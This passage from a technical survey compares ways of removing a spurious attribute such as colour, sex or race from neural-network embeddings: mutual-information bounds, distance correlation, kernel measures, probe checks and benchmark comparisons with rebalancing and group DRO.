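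With a discrete attribute, q is a bias predictor, and CLUB combines two losses described earlier. If all attribute values are equally common, minimising CLUB means raising the predictor's cross-entropy, as gradient reversal does, and lowering Alvi and colleagues' confusion loss, with equal weight on each. Kim and colleagues had already tried this combination on their dogs and cats dataset.

For two colours, one image's contribution to CLUB is half the predictor's log-odds for the true colour. Minimising CLUB therefore pushes these log-odds down with a constant gradient of 0.5 (in nats), however confident the predictor is. This is an advantage when the predictor is right and confident, because reversed cross-entropy then gives almost no gradient. But the gradient stays the same after the predictor has become wrong, so the encoder can keep lowering the penalty by pushing the log-odds further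 below zero. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm updates the predictor before every encoder update, which limits this but does not prevent it.

CLUB differs more from a bias predictor when the attribute is continuous, in which case the network q can output the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Comparing every embedding with every attribute value in a batch of n takes n² evaluations, but comparing each embedding with one randomly chosen attribute value is enough for an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. This does not hold for MINE, because it takes the logarithm of an average over the batch.

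On simulated data with known mutual information, CLUB's estimates were mostly above the true value and MINE's were mostly below it, and CLUB had the smallest average error. It is less clear that the bound itself improves training. In one experiment on compressing digit images, Cheng and colleagues knew the exact conditional distribution and compared it with a learned one. The learned version, which has the weaker guarantee, had a slightly lower error rate (1.10% against 1.12%). They suggest that the extra noise helped the network to generalise.

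### A decoder that already knows the bias

Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound that needs no bias predictor. The encoder computes Z from the input X alone, so B tells us nothing more about Z once X is known. The chain rule then gives

I(Z;B) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|B)

The last term is H(X|B) − H(X|Z,B). To estimate H(X|Z,B), they train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the embedding and the attribute together. The decoder's loss, the average of log 1/p(x|z,b), is at least H(X|Z,B), so

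I(Z;B) ≤ I(Z;X) + reconstruction loss − H(X|B)

The final term depends only on the data. Minimising the other two terms compresses the embedding while keeping it useful for reconstruction. Since the decoder already receives the colour, storing it in Z makes the embedding less compressed without improving the reconstruction.

This bound holds for any decoder, so a poor decoder can only make the estimate too high. The encoder and decoder also minimise the same loss, so training is not adversarial.

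But an estimate that is too high can also do harm. Suppose that the input consists only of the label and the colour from the two-colour example, so H(X|B) is 0.286 bits. The following table gives the bound in bits:

| Embedding records | Ideal decoder | Decoder that ignores Z |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 + 0 − 0.286 = 0.714 | 1 + 0.286 − 0.286 = 1 |
| Colour | 1 + 0.286 − 0.286 = 1 | 1 + 0.286 − 0.286 = 1 |

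With the ideal decoder, the bound equals the mutual information. With the other decoder, it is 1 bit for both embeddings, so the penalty is the same for both and only discourages storing any information. A decoder that generates digits poorly would have a similar effect on shape information.

Training the decoder may also take more computation than training a bias predictor, because the decoder has to model the entire input. For a chest X-ray, that is far harder than predicting the patient's sex. The compression term, I(Z;X), is infinite for continuous data unless the encoder adds random noise to its output. Moyer and colleagues use Gaussian noise and estimate the term by comparing every pair of images in the batch. This takes n² operations for a batch of n images, but they reduce to fast matrix algebra.

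Also, nobody knows H(X|B) for real images, so the bound can guide training but can't guarantee that at most 0.1 bits remain. On the census records, a new predictor still identified gender 77.6% of the time after this training, which is lower than after adversarial training but well above the majority rate.

### Distance correlation

Other measures of dependence need no trained estimator. They are not expressed in bits, but they can be computed from the current batch, so they are never out of date.

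Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced **distance correlation**. It tests whether pairs of images that are far apart in the embedding also tend to be far apart in the attribute. For a batch of n images, the calculation is as follows:

1. Compute the distance a(k,l) between the embeddings of every two images k and l, and the distance b(k,l) between their attribute values.
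2. Centre each table of distances by subtracting its row mean and column mean from every entry and adding back the overall mean. Call the results A(k,l) and B(k,l).
3. Average the products to get the squared distance covariance: dCov²(Z,B) = (1/n²) Σ A(k,l) B(k,l).
4. Divide by √(dCov²(Z,Z) × dCov²(B,B)) and take the square root.

The result lies between 0 and 1. For the full distribution, rather than a batch, it is zero exactly when Z and B are independent, provided the average distances are finite. This holds for vectors of any dimension and for nonlinear relationships.

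A small example shows how it can disagree with mutual information. One embedding records only the label, as 0 or 1. The other is the coordinate from the first section whose linear correlation with colour is zero:

| Embedding | I(Z;B), bits | CLUB, bits | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.714 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| 0 for red, −1 or +1 for blue | 1 | Infinite | 0.67 |

Distance correlation detects the coordinate's dependence on colour but scores it lower than the label-only embedding's. A penalty on distance correlation would therefore favour the embedding that reveals the colour.

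CLUB agrees with mutual information here, but not always. It is infinite whenever some embedding rules out a colour, because the shuffled pairs then include an event of probability zero. An embedding that revealed the colour of one image in ten and nothing about the others would hold only 0.1 bits, but its CLUB would also be infinite. (A learned q never outputs exactly zero, so in practice the value would be large but finite.)

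Distance correlation depends on the relative scale of the embedding's coordinates, though not on its overall scale. Suppose one coordinate records the colour as 0 or 1, and another records an unrelated coin toss as 0 or 10. The mutual information with colour is still 1 bit, but the distance correlation is only 0.23. So an encoder could lower the penalty by adding irrelevant variation instead of removing the colour.

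Distance correlation also has the same conflict between removing the bias and keeping the label. It is 0.90 for an embedding of the label and 1 for an embedding of the colour, so it penalises the two almost equally. This may be why Müller and Berens got good results with it only after rebalancing the data.

Computing the distances takes about n² operations for a batch of n examples. In Müller and Berens' X-ray experiment, training converged in 14 minutes with distance correlation and 52 minutes with MINE. Distance correlation is noisy when estimated from a small batch, and the noise does not average out to zero because the estimate cannot be negative. For two unrelated coin tosses and a batch of 50, the size used in the X-ray experiment, the estimate is typically about 0.14.

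*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) adapts a conditional version of distance correlation to neural networks, which removes the conflict with the label. For each image, the method weights the other images by how similar their labels are to its own, computes the distance correlation with these weights, and then averages over the images. Computing this directly for a batch of n images requires a table of n³ numbers. For a batch of 1,024, that is 1.07 billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes. *DISCO* rearranges the formula to get the same value using tables of only n² numbers.

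The penalty applies to the network's predictions rather than its embedding Z, so attribute information may remain in Z as long as it does not affect the output. The method handles continuous attributes and several attributes at once, but it still has to learn from the few conflicting examples in each batch.

### Kernel measures

*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, published in 2005, introduced the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or **HSIC**. It follows the same steps as distance covariance but replaces distances with similarities, which a kernel function computes. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

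k(z,z′) = exp(−|z − z′|² / 2σ²)

Let K be the table of similarities between embeddings and L the table for attribute values, both centred as before. Then

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K(k,l) L(k,l)

With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero for the full distribution only if Z and B are independent. With linear kernels, which multiply the coordinates, a value of zero means only that Z and B have no linear correlation. If we use negative distances as the similarities, the minus signs cancel and HSIC becomes the squared distance covariance.

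**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD), which Veitch and colleagues and Makar and colleagues used as their penalty, compares two distributions. To test for independence from a two-valued attribute, we compare the embeddings of red images with those of blue images:

MMD² = (average similarity of two red images) + (average similarity of two blue images) − 2 × (average similarity of a red and a blue image)

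With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the embedding has the same distribution for both colours, which means that it does not depend on the colour. If both colours are equally common and L is 1 for matching colours and 0 otherwise, HSIC is exactly one-eighth of MMD². MMD is awkward for an attribute with many values, because each value needs its own comparison, and a continuous attribute has to be binned first. HSIC can handle a continuous attribute without binning, given a suitable kernel for it. Both measures take about n² operations per batch.

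The choice of the width σ matters a great deal. For the coordinate that is 0 for red and −1 or +1 for blue, MMD² is:

| Kernel width σ | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.00007 |

With the narrow kernel, the value is high, but the encoder gets no useful gradient because red and blue images have almost zero similarity and moving them slightly closer changes almost nothing. The wide kernel responds mainly to differences between averages, and here the average is zero for both colours.

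A fixed kernel width also lets the encoder lower the penalty without reducing the embedding's dependence on the bias. With σ = 1, dividing the embedding by ten lowers MMD² from 0.35 to 0.00007, and the classifier can undo the change by multiplying its weights by ten. Setting σ in proportion to the typical distance in the batch prevents this. Müller and Berens used a mixture of kernels with widths from 1/8 to 8, which covers more scales, but the range is still fixed.

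### Comparing two parts of an embedding

Many medical-imaging methods do not compare the embedding with the attribute directly. Müller and Berens, for example, penalised the dependence between the part of the embedding reserved for the disease (Z₁) and the part reserved for the attribute (Z₂). *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* had earlier done the same with mutual information and distance correlation.

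This indirect approach is sound for those two measures if Z₂ captures the attribute fully. The data-processing inequality then gives I(Z₁;B) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂), so making the parts independent also removes the attribute from Z₁. If Z₂ captures the attribute only partly, the remaining information about it can stay in Z₁ without a penalty. In the X-ray experiment with distance correlation, a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered the patient's sex from Z₂ with 90% accuracy, so Z₂ may have missed some information about sex.

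The same substitution does not work for MMD. Müller and Berens' formula measures how much the distributions of Z₁ and Z₂ differ, not whether the two parts are independent. If both parts record the colour in the same way, their distributions are identical and the penalty is zero, even though each part determines the other. Two independent parts with different distributions would have a positive penalty.

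Their results fit this explanation. They applied an artificial filter to retinal scans so that it correlated with a sign of eye disease. Without a penalty, a nearest-neighbour classifier detected the filter from the disease part with 84% accuracy, and the disease from the filter part with 61%. With the MMD penalty, these figures rose to 88% and 76%. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may have done badly because kernels are sensitive to how the features are distributed. But even an ideal kernel would not make this comparison a test of independence. Makar and colleagues made the correct comparison in their X-ray experiment, between the embeddings of men and those of women.

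### Orthogonality as a stand-in

Some recent work replaces mutual information with a much simpler penalty. In *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, Mai and Han (2026) study sentiment and emotion in video, speech and text. They split the features of each medium into an invariant part, used for prediction, and a spurious part. Their theory requires minimising the mutual information between the parts, but their training code pushes the two vectors towards orthogonality instead. They describe this as a practical approximation and note that orthogonality is necessary but not sufficient for independence.

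Independence requires zero correlation between features, but features with zero correlation can still depend on each other nonlinearly. The paper's formula standardises the features, then multiplies each example's whole invariant vector by the whole spurious vector of every example in the batch, with a lower weight for pairs from different examples, so it does not compare individual features.

This can miss even a linear link. Let c be −1 for red images and +1 for blue ones, and suppose that the two parts are

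(c, −c, c, −c) and (c, c, −c, −c)

The products of their coordinates cancel for every pair of images, so the penalty is zero even though either part reveals the colour. If both parts used the first pattern, but with separate coin tosses for c, they would be independent and the penalty would be large. The penalty therefore encourages the parts to use different directions in the feature space, whatever information they contain.

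Mai and Han found that removing the term reduced accuracy on a sentiment benchmark from 89.6% to 86.9%, so the term can still be useful. Their method doesn't use labels for a known bias, and it combines the term with others that make the invariant part insensitive to added noise and preserve the original input. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the two parts had become independent.

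This table compares the penalties and gives the computation each needs for one batch of n examples. The guarantees for distance correlation, HSIC and MMD apply to the full distribution rather than to a single batch.

| Penalty | Guarantee | Extra networks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias predictor or MINE | Lower bound on I(Z;B) | One | About n evaluations per update, often with several updates |
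| CLUB | Upper bound if its network is accurate enough | One | n or n² evaluations, plus updates to the network |
| Moyer and colleagues' bound | Upper bound, but with an unknown constant | A decoder | n reconstructions and n² comparisons |
| Distance correlation | Zero only under independence | None | n² distances |
| HSIC with Gaussian kernels | Zero only under independence | None | n² similarities |
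| MMD across attribute values, Gaussian kernel | Zero only under independence | None | n² similarities |
| MMD between two parts of the embedding | None about independence | None for the penalty | n² similarities |
| Mai and Han's orthogonality term | None about independence | None for the penalty | n² products |

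## How is the penalty tuned, and how can one check that the bias is gone?

People usually set a number like λ by training several networks with different values and keeping the one that scores highest on validation data, a labelled sample held out from training. But this sample normally has the same spurious correlation as the training set. In the two-colour example, a classifier that uses only colour gets 95% of it right. A network that has learned shape imperfectly and gets 94% right in every group would score lower, although on balanced data it would still get 94% and the colour classifier only 50%.

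Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, measured how much the choice of validation data matters. They trained nine versions of each of several methods, with different learning rates and weight decays, and selected among them by the score

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

where p_g is group g's share of the training data and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary validation accuracy, α = 0 counts all groups equally, and a negative α favours the rare groups. They varied α from −1 to 2. When the task was to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, the accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, depended heavily on α for reweighting and group DRO. Kim and colleagues' method was much less sensitive, but it also failed to improve on ordinary training (79.2% against 80.3%, averaged over groups).

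### A rule that needs no unbiased data

Ragonesi and colleagues propose choosing the largest λ at which the network still fits the training labels and the estimated mutual information still falls. They compared λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 on the coloured digits. A larger λ lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on randomly coloured test digits, but also made training accuracy less stable. At a colour variance of 0.03, test accuracy was 66.4% with no penalty and 95.9% with λ = 1. Using their rule, they chose λ = 1 for the digits, and 0.5 and 0.9 for the two sets of faces.

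A sensible limit on the penalty is the largest value at which the network still fits the training labels. In the running example, optimising the exact objective preserves all the label information up to λ = 1.08, but training accuracy drops to 73% by λ = 1.2, so an excessive penalty is easy to notice.

An embedding that fits the labels contains at least I(Y;B) bits of information about the attribute, so in the running example successful training lowers the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.714 bits rather than to zero. One can compute this minimum before training by counting how often each label occurs with each attribute value. If the estimated mutual information ends up well below the minimum while the network still fits the labels, the estimator is missing some of the information.

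In the face training set of older women and younger men, age reveals gender completely, so an embedding that fits the gender labels must hold about 0.69 nats of information about age if the sexes are equally common. Ragonesi and colleagues report that the penalty brought the estimate of this information closer to zero, but an estimate under 0.69 nats would mean that the network no longer fitted all the labels or that the estimate was too low.

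The floor may also explain the instability at high λ. Encoding the label lowers the task loss by H(Y) but raises the penalty term by λI(Y;B). In the running example, the net gain is 1 bit at λ = 0, 0.643 bits at λ = 0.5 and 0.286 bits at λ = 1. Where label and attribute always coincide, as in these faces, the net gain is (1 − λ)H(Y), which at λ = 0.9 is only a tenth of H(Y). Errors in the penalty's gradient can easily outweigh that. The conditional penalty and weighting the data both avoid this problem.

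Accuracy alone is not always enough to choose λ. Ragonesi and colleagues also predicted credit risk from 1,000 German customer records while removing information about whether the customer was over 25. Their aim was fairness, so they did not expect accuracy to improve. At λ = 0.5, accuracy had not yet dropped, and the difference in true-positive rates between younger and older customers had shrunk substantially. At λ = 1, accuracy was 72% and the difference was 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5 points over ten runs.

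### Selecting on balanced data

Performance on a small balanced validation set is a more direct guide, because it is what the penalty should improve and it doesn't depend on the estimator. The attribute labels that the penalty requires are enough to build this set if some conflicting examples exist.

A balanced validation set need not be large. If a network is 80% accurate in every group, a balanced set of 200 images, half of them conflicting, estimates its accuracy with a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging the group accuracies from an ordinary validation set of 1,000 images, only about 50 of them conflicting, gives a similar standard error of 2.9 points. Neither set is large enough to distinguish values of λ whose accuracies differ by a point or two. In a dataset of 60,000 images with 5% conflicting, the balanced set would use 100 of the 3,000 conflicting images.

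Ragonesi and colleagues' rule can still be used when there are no conflicting examples, but it can't distinguish a network that uses shape from one that uses colour.

### What goes wrong in training

The penalty should normally apply to the layer that feeds the final classifier. Penalising an earlier layer also constrains everything computed from it, but earlier layers are usually wider, which makes mutual information harder to estimate. Penalising only the prediction leaves the attribute in the embedding, where a classifier retrained for another purpose could use it.

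A narrow embedding has less room for information about the task. When Müller and Berens used distance correlation on rebalanced data, the two-dimensional disease part of the embedding collapsed onto a line. They suggest that wider embeddings might capture more complex features. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that projects an existing embedding onto a chosen number of dimensions. The attribute was harder to recover when the method kept fewer dimensions.

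Small batches may contain no examples of a rare group. If Müller and Berens' batches of 50 X-rays are drawn at random, about 8% contain no conflicting images, and almost half lack at least one of the two conflicting groups. When a group is missing, a conditional penalty has nothing to compare within that group's label. Drawing a fixed number of images from each group solves this, but the loss must then account for the changed proportions.

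The estimator must also be kept up to date as the encoder changes. Müller and Berens updated the encoder only once per pass through the data, then updated MINE on all the remaining batches. To check whether the bias predictor is lagging, one can stop updating the encoder for a while and continue training the predictor. If its loss falls substantially, it was out of date and needs more updates per encoder step.

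Clipping the penalty's gradient keeps it from dominating the task's gradient, but it can make a search over λ misleading. Belghazi and colleagues scale the penalty's gradient down to the length of the task's gradient whenever it is longer. If λ multiplies the penalty's gradient before clipping, raising λ has no further effect once clipping is active, and the results may look stable only because the effective weight has stopped changing.

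### A defeated bias predictor is not proof

A bias predictor may perform at chance level because it is weak or out of date, so a fresh probe is needed to check that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this check on tweets. They removed emoji and user mentions from the text, then trained an LSTM encoder, a network that reads text one word at a time, to predict either the sentiment of the missing emoji or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes to be removed were the tweet author's race (inferred from location and wording), gender and age group.

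They balanced the data so that label and attribute were unrelated and guessing was 50% accurate for each. The minimum mutual information was therefore zero, and removing the attribute did not require removing the label. They trained the encoder against a bias predictor with gradient reversal. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, or probe, on its embeddings of the same tweets. The probe had the same architecture as the bias predictor.

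With race as the attribute and sentiment as the task, the bias predictor's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, but the probe reached 56.0%. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The following table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for each pairing:

| Task | Attribute | After ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
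| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some information. If the attribute has two equally common values, predicting it with 64.5% accuracy implies at least 0.06 bits of information about it, and 56.0% accuracy implies at least 0.01 bits. For gender and age, though, adversarial training made little difference.

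Elazar and Goldberg tried making the bias predictor larger and deeper, resetting its weights at intervals, training it before the encoder began to respond, and using several predictors at once. None of these stopped the leakage in every case. Five predictors reduced the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but the encoder learned nothing about sentiment for the first five epochs, and with ten predictors it could not learn the task at all.

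Their results for different penalty weights are evidence against choosing λ by the estimate from training. In the sentiment task, λ = 3 was the largest value they tried at which the network still learned; at λ = 5 its accuracy stayed at 50%. With λ = 3 the bias predictor was within 0.1 points of chance, yet the probe identified race with 60.2% accuracy, compared with 56.0% at λ = 1. Choosing the largest λ at which the network still learned would therefore have given the network that leaked more information about race. The problem may be smaller with MINE and 80 estimator updates per encoder update, but checking this requires a fresh probe.

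Leakage is still common in recent work. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested methods for removing race or gender from language-model embeddings by training several kinds of non-linear probe and reporting the accuracy of the best one. After the best earlier methods, probe accuracy was still 12 to 14 points above chance on BERT embeddings fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above on frozen ones. The paper's method, which minimises HSIC in repeated stages, brought probe accuracy close to chance.

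In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) argue that existing non-linear methods leave it unclear whether the attribute is gone or merely harder to recover. They combine an HSIC penalty with a decoder that, much like Moyer and colleagues' decoder, reconstructs the input from the embedding and the attribute. They prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together remove the attribute and keep everything else. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, and it does not show that training achieves both conditions.

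They therefore also rely on fresh probes. They train a separate network for each penalty weight λ and plot task accuracy against probe accuracy, which is a better basis for choosing λ than the estimate from training. On short biographies encoded by BERT, their method predicted profession with about 74% accuracy, while the probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance. At the same probe accuracy, Akbari and colleagues' method reached only about 61% on profession, even though it used profession labels.

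### When the probe misleads

When the label and the attribute are correlated, the accuracy lost by removing the attribute is easy to misinterpret. Akbari and colleagues skewed a set of tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. Removing race then reduced sentiment accuracy more than it did with less skewed data. This larger drop is expected even with a perfect estimate of HSIC, because sentiment is so correlated with race in these data that no predictor independent of race could exceed 70% accuracy. Akbari and colleagues instead attribute the drop to a biased estimate of HSIC.

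Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe for an attribute can use task features even when the embedding has separate attribute features that predict the attribute perfectly. This happens when the probe is trained to maximise its margin (the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest examples) and the task features separate the attribute's values on the examples nearest the boundary. High probe accuracy may therefore come partly from the task label.

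A similar argument applies to the bias predictor in adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues construct two encoders, one free of the attribute and one not, that give a linear bias predictor the same accuracy. The encoder that uses the attribute has the larger margin on the main task, so training can favour it. The proofs assume linear classifiers on top of a frozen encoder, but experiments with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, gave consistent results. In one experiment, the task was to recognise contradictions and the attribute was the presence of words such as "never". After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy levelled off above 50%, at a value that rose with the share of aligned examples. Kumar and colleagues point out that this would happen even if removal had succeeded, because the label alone predicts the attribute that well. The probe could also reach the same accuracy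 if removal had failed.

Using equal numbers of each attribute value does not prevent this. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes trained on equal numbers of examples with and without a concept often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. To rule out the label as an explanation, the attribute values must be equally common within each label.

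The table shows how much the choice of data matters. It gives the accuracy of the best possible probe for colour on four embeddings from the running example. In the last column, the probe also receives the label, and both colours are equally common within each label.

| Embedding records | Training data | Balanced data | Balanced data, within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 95% | 50% | 50% |
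| Colour only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Low", "high" or "undecided" (the optimum under strict independence) | 50% | 74% | 97% |
| Whether the image is aligned or conflicting | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The label-only embedding, the desired result, fails badly on the training data and passes on balanced data. The three-valued embedding does the reverse. The last embedding passes both tests and fails only when probed within each label, so that is the strictest of these tests. The probe should also be trained within each label, because a probe trained on correlated data may learn to infer colour from the label and miss a weaker trace of colour.

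### Testing what the classifier uses

A probe tests whether the attribute is present, but the classifier may not use it. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues question whether leakage alone shows that removal has failed. They propose a "spuriousness score", which compares the classifier's accuracy on conflicting examples with that of a clean classifier:

score = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|

The clean classifier learns from examples with a single attribute value, such as only red digits, so the attribute cannot help it. If it classifies 90% of the conflicting examples correctly and the penalised network classifies 72% correctly, the score is (90 − 72)/90 = 0.2. In the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero, and on three other datasets it brought no significant reduction. Applied to a clean classifier, adversarial training made it *more* dependent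 on the attribute. The researchers who ran these tests recommend checking any removal method on a clean classifier, which should remain independent of the attribute.

*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers with another behavioural test. It takes examples where a cue contradicts the label and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often than when the cue is absent. For the digits, this means comparing how often the classifier labels red high digits "low" with how often it does so for blue ones. An ordinary validation set of 1,000 images has about 25 red high digits and 475 blue ones. If the classifier gets 5 of the red and 24 of the blue wrong, a standard test for two proportions already shows a clear difference.

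Accuracy on an inverted test set is the simplest check of this kind, but a network that has overcorrected can also score well on it. The three-valued embedding, for example, does best on inverted data and worst on data like the training set. A network that ignores colour should score about the same on both, and on balanced data. Networks with similar scores can also differ in how much information about the bias their embeddings retain. On Müller and Berens' inverted X-rays, rebalancing gave an AUROC of 84 alone and 85 with distance correlation, but a probe predicted the patient's sex from the disease features with 67% and 54% accuracy respectively.

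### A checking procedure

These results suggest combining a probe with a test of behaviour:

1. Before training, set aside one balanced sample for choosing λ and separate data for the final tests. Compute I(Y;B) from the training labels.
2. Train a network for each value of λ and compare them on the balanced sample. With an unconditional penalty, distrust any estimate that falls below I(Y;B) while the network still fits its labels.
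3. Freeze the encoder and train several fresh non-linear probes, each at least as expressive as the network's own classifier. Train and test them within each label, with all attribute values equally common, and use new examples for the test. Report the most accurate probe.
4. Repeat the probes with shuffled attribute values to see what chance alone produces. With two attribute values and 200 test images, even 57% is within two standard errors of chance. With 10,000, the limit is 51%.
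5. Compare the network's accuracy on balanced data, inverted data and data like the training set. A drop on the inverted set points to the shortcut, and a rise points to overcorrection.

If the probe succeeds but the three accuracies agree, the attribute is still in the embedding, but the classifier makes little use of it. That may be good enough for a fixed classifier, but anyone who later trains a new classifier on the same embedding should repeat the last step. If a dataset has no conflicting examples, each label occurs with only one attribute value, so steps 3 and 5 need data from elsewhere.

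## How does it compare with adversarial training and reweighting in direct tests?

Most of the gains described so far are over ordinary training or another penalty. Anyone with attribute labels can also use them more simply, by changing each group's weight in training. Few studies run both approaches on the same data. *BiasFlow* (2026), for example, mentions adversarial removal and concept erasure, but its baselines are reweighting, last-layer retraining and methods that optimise for the worst group. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) uses much the same baselines.

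### Oversampling, group DRO and last-layer retraining

**Oversampling** repeats images from the rare groups until every group appears equally often. In the two-colour example, each conflicting image then appears 19 times as often as each aligned one. Multiplying each image's loss by a balancing weight has the same effect on average. Subsampling discards aligned images instead, which would leave only 10% of the data here. That can be costly. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained networks on smaller and smaller random subsets of the birds-and-backgrounds photographs. Average accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the worst group fell substantially. (Their subsets kept the original correlation, so balanced ones may do better.)

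**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

minimise (maximum over groups g of the average loss on g)

The following table gives the values of these objectives, in bits, for four networks in the two-colour example. The last column is the mutual-information penalty with λ = 1.

| Network | Average loss | Average with equal groups | Worst group's loss | Average loss + I(Z;B) |
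|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour, 95% sure of the usual label | 0.286 | 2.20 | 4.32 | 1.286 |
| Uses shape, 80% sure of the correct label | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 1.036 |
| Uses colour and has memorised the conflicting images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses shape, fully trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.714 |

Partway through training, the average loss is lower for the colour network than for the shape network. All three remedies reverse this, favouring shape by 0.25 bits with the penalty, 1.88 bits with equal groups and 4 bits with group DRO. So while the network is still making errors on the conflicting images, rebalancing favours shape much more strongly than the penalty does.

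Once a network fits every training image, though, rebalancing and group DRO no longer favour either solution. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that large networks fitted all the groups perfectly, which left group DRO nothing to improve, but still did badly on new images from some groups. Penalising large weights more strongly than usual, or stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

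The mutual-information penalty still separates the last two rows of the table, but only if the third network's embedding records the colour. A large encoder could itself memorise the conflicting images and output an embedding that, for training images, contains only the label. The penalty would then miss the shortcut too.

**Last-layer retraining** leaves the embedding alone. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced it under the name deep feature reweighting. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) sets out the steps:

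1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the encoder and compute the embeddings of a small set of images in which all groups are equally common.
3. Fit a new final layer to these embeddings with logistic regression.

Retraining only the last layer assumes that ordinary training has already produced useful shape features but given them too little weight. Kirichenko needed only minutes on one GPU to do this for large networks trained on ImageNet. But if the encoder has lost the shape information, no final layer can recover it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

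The mutual information penalty, oversampling and group DRO all need attribute labels for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set.

### When a group is empty

Rebalancing needs at least some conflicting examples. An empty group has no images to repeat and no loss to minimise, and last-layer retraining would need images of that group from another source. If only one of the four groups is empty, oversampling can still equalise the other three, but label and colour then have 0.25 bits of mutual information instead of zero.

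The unconditional penalty can still be computed when both conflicting groups are empty, because it needs only examples of each attribute value. Kim and colleagues' gains on dogs and cats came from data of this kind, but the objective does not guarantee similar gains on other datasets. Kavak and colleagues argue that if the label determines the attribute, debiasing is generally impossible without further guidance, whatever the method.

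### A benchmark with X-rays, digits and retinal scans

The most complete direct comparison is the 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens. Besides the chest X-rays, in which sex predicts fluid around the lungs, it uses two other datasets. One has handwritten digits labelled low or high, with thin or thick strokes as the attribute. The other has retinal scans labelled for the presence of drusen (deposits under the retina), with an artificial image filter as the attribute.

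In all three training sets, the two label values were about equally common, as were the two attribute values, and 95% of the images were aligned, so the numbers from the two-colour example also apply here. For each method, they trained five networks, each time holding out a different fifth of the data, and kept the version with the lowest loss on the held-out part. They then tested on the original test images, a balanced selection, and an inverted selection in which 95% of the images were conflicting.

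Rebalancing here means oversampling, and adversarial training means gradient reversal on a single embedding of four numbers. All the other networks split the four numbers into two for the label (Z₁) and two for the attribute (Z₂), with a linear classifier on each pair, so MINE estimated I(Z₁;Z₂) rather than I(Z;B). This does not avoid the conflict with the label, because if Z₁ determines the label and Z₂ determines the attribute, I(Z₁;Z₂) is at least I(Y;B), which is again 0.714 bits.

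The table gives the AUROC on the inverted test sets, with the standard deviation over the five networks. It omits maximum mean discrepancy, which in this study did not measure independence.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 |
| Gradient reversal | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 96 ± 1 | 72 ± 9 | 92 ± 4 |
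| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |
| MINE and rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone gained 38 points over ordinary training and MINE gained 39. Given five networks per method and the spread in their scores, the standard error of the difference between the two methods is about 2.6 points, so there is no evidence here that MINE's classifier was more accurate. On balanced X-rays, both methods scored 88.

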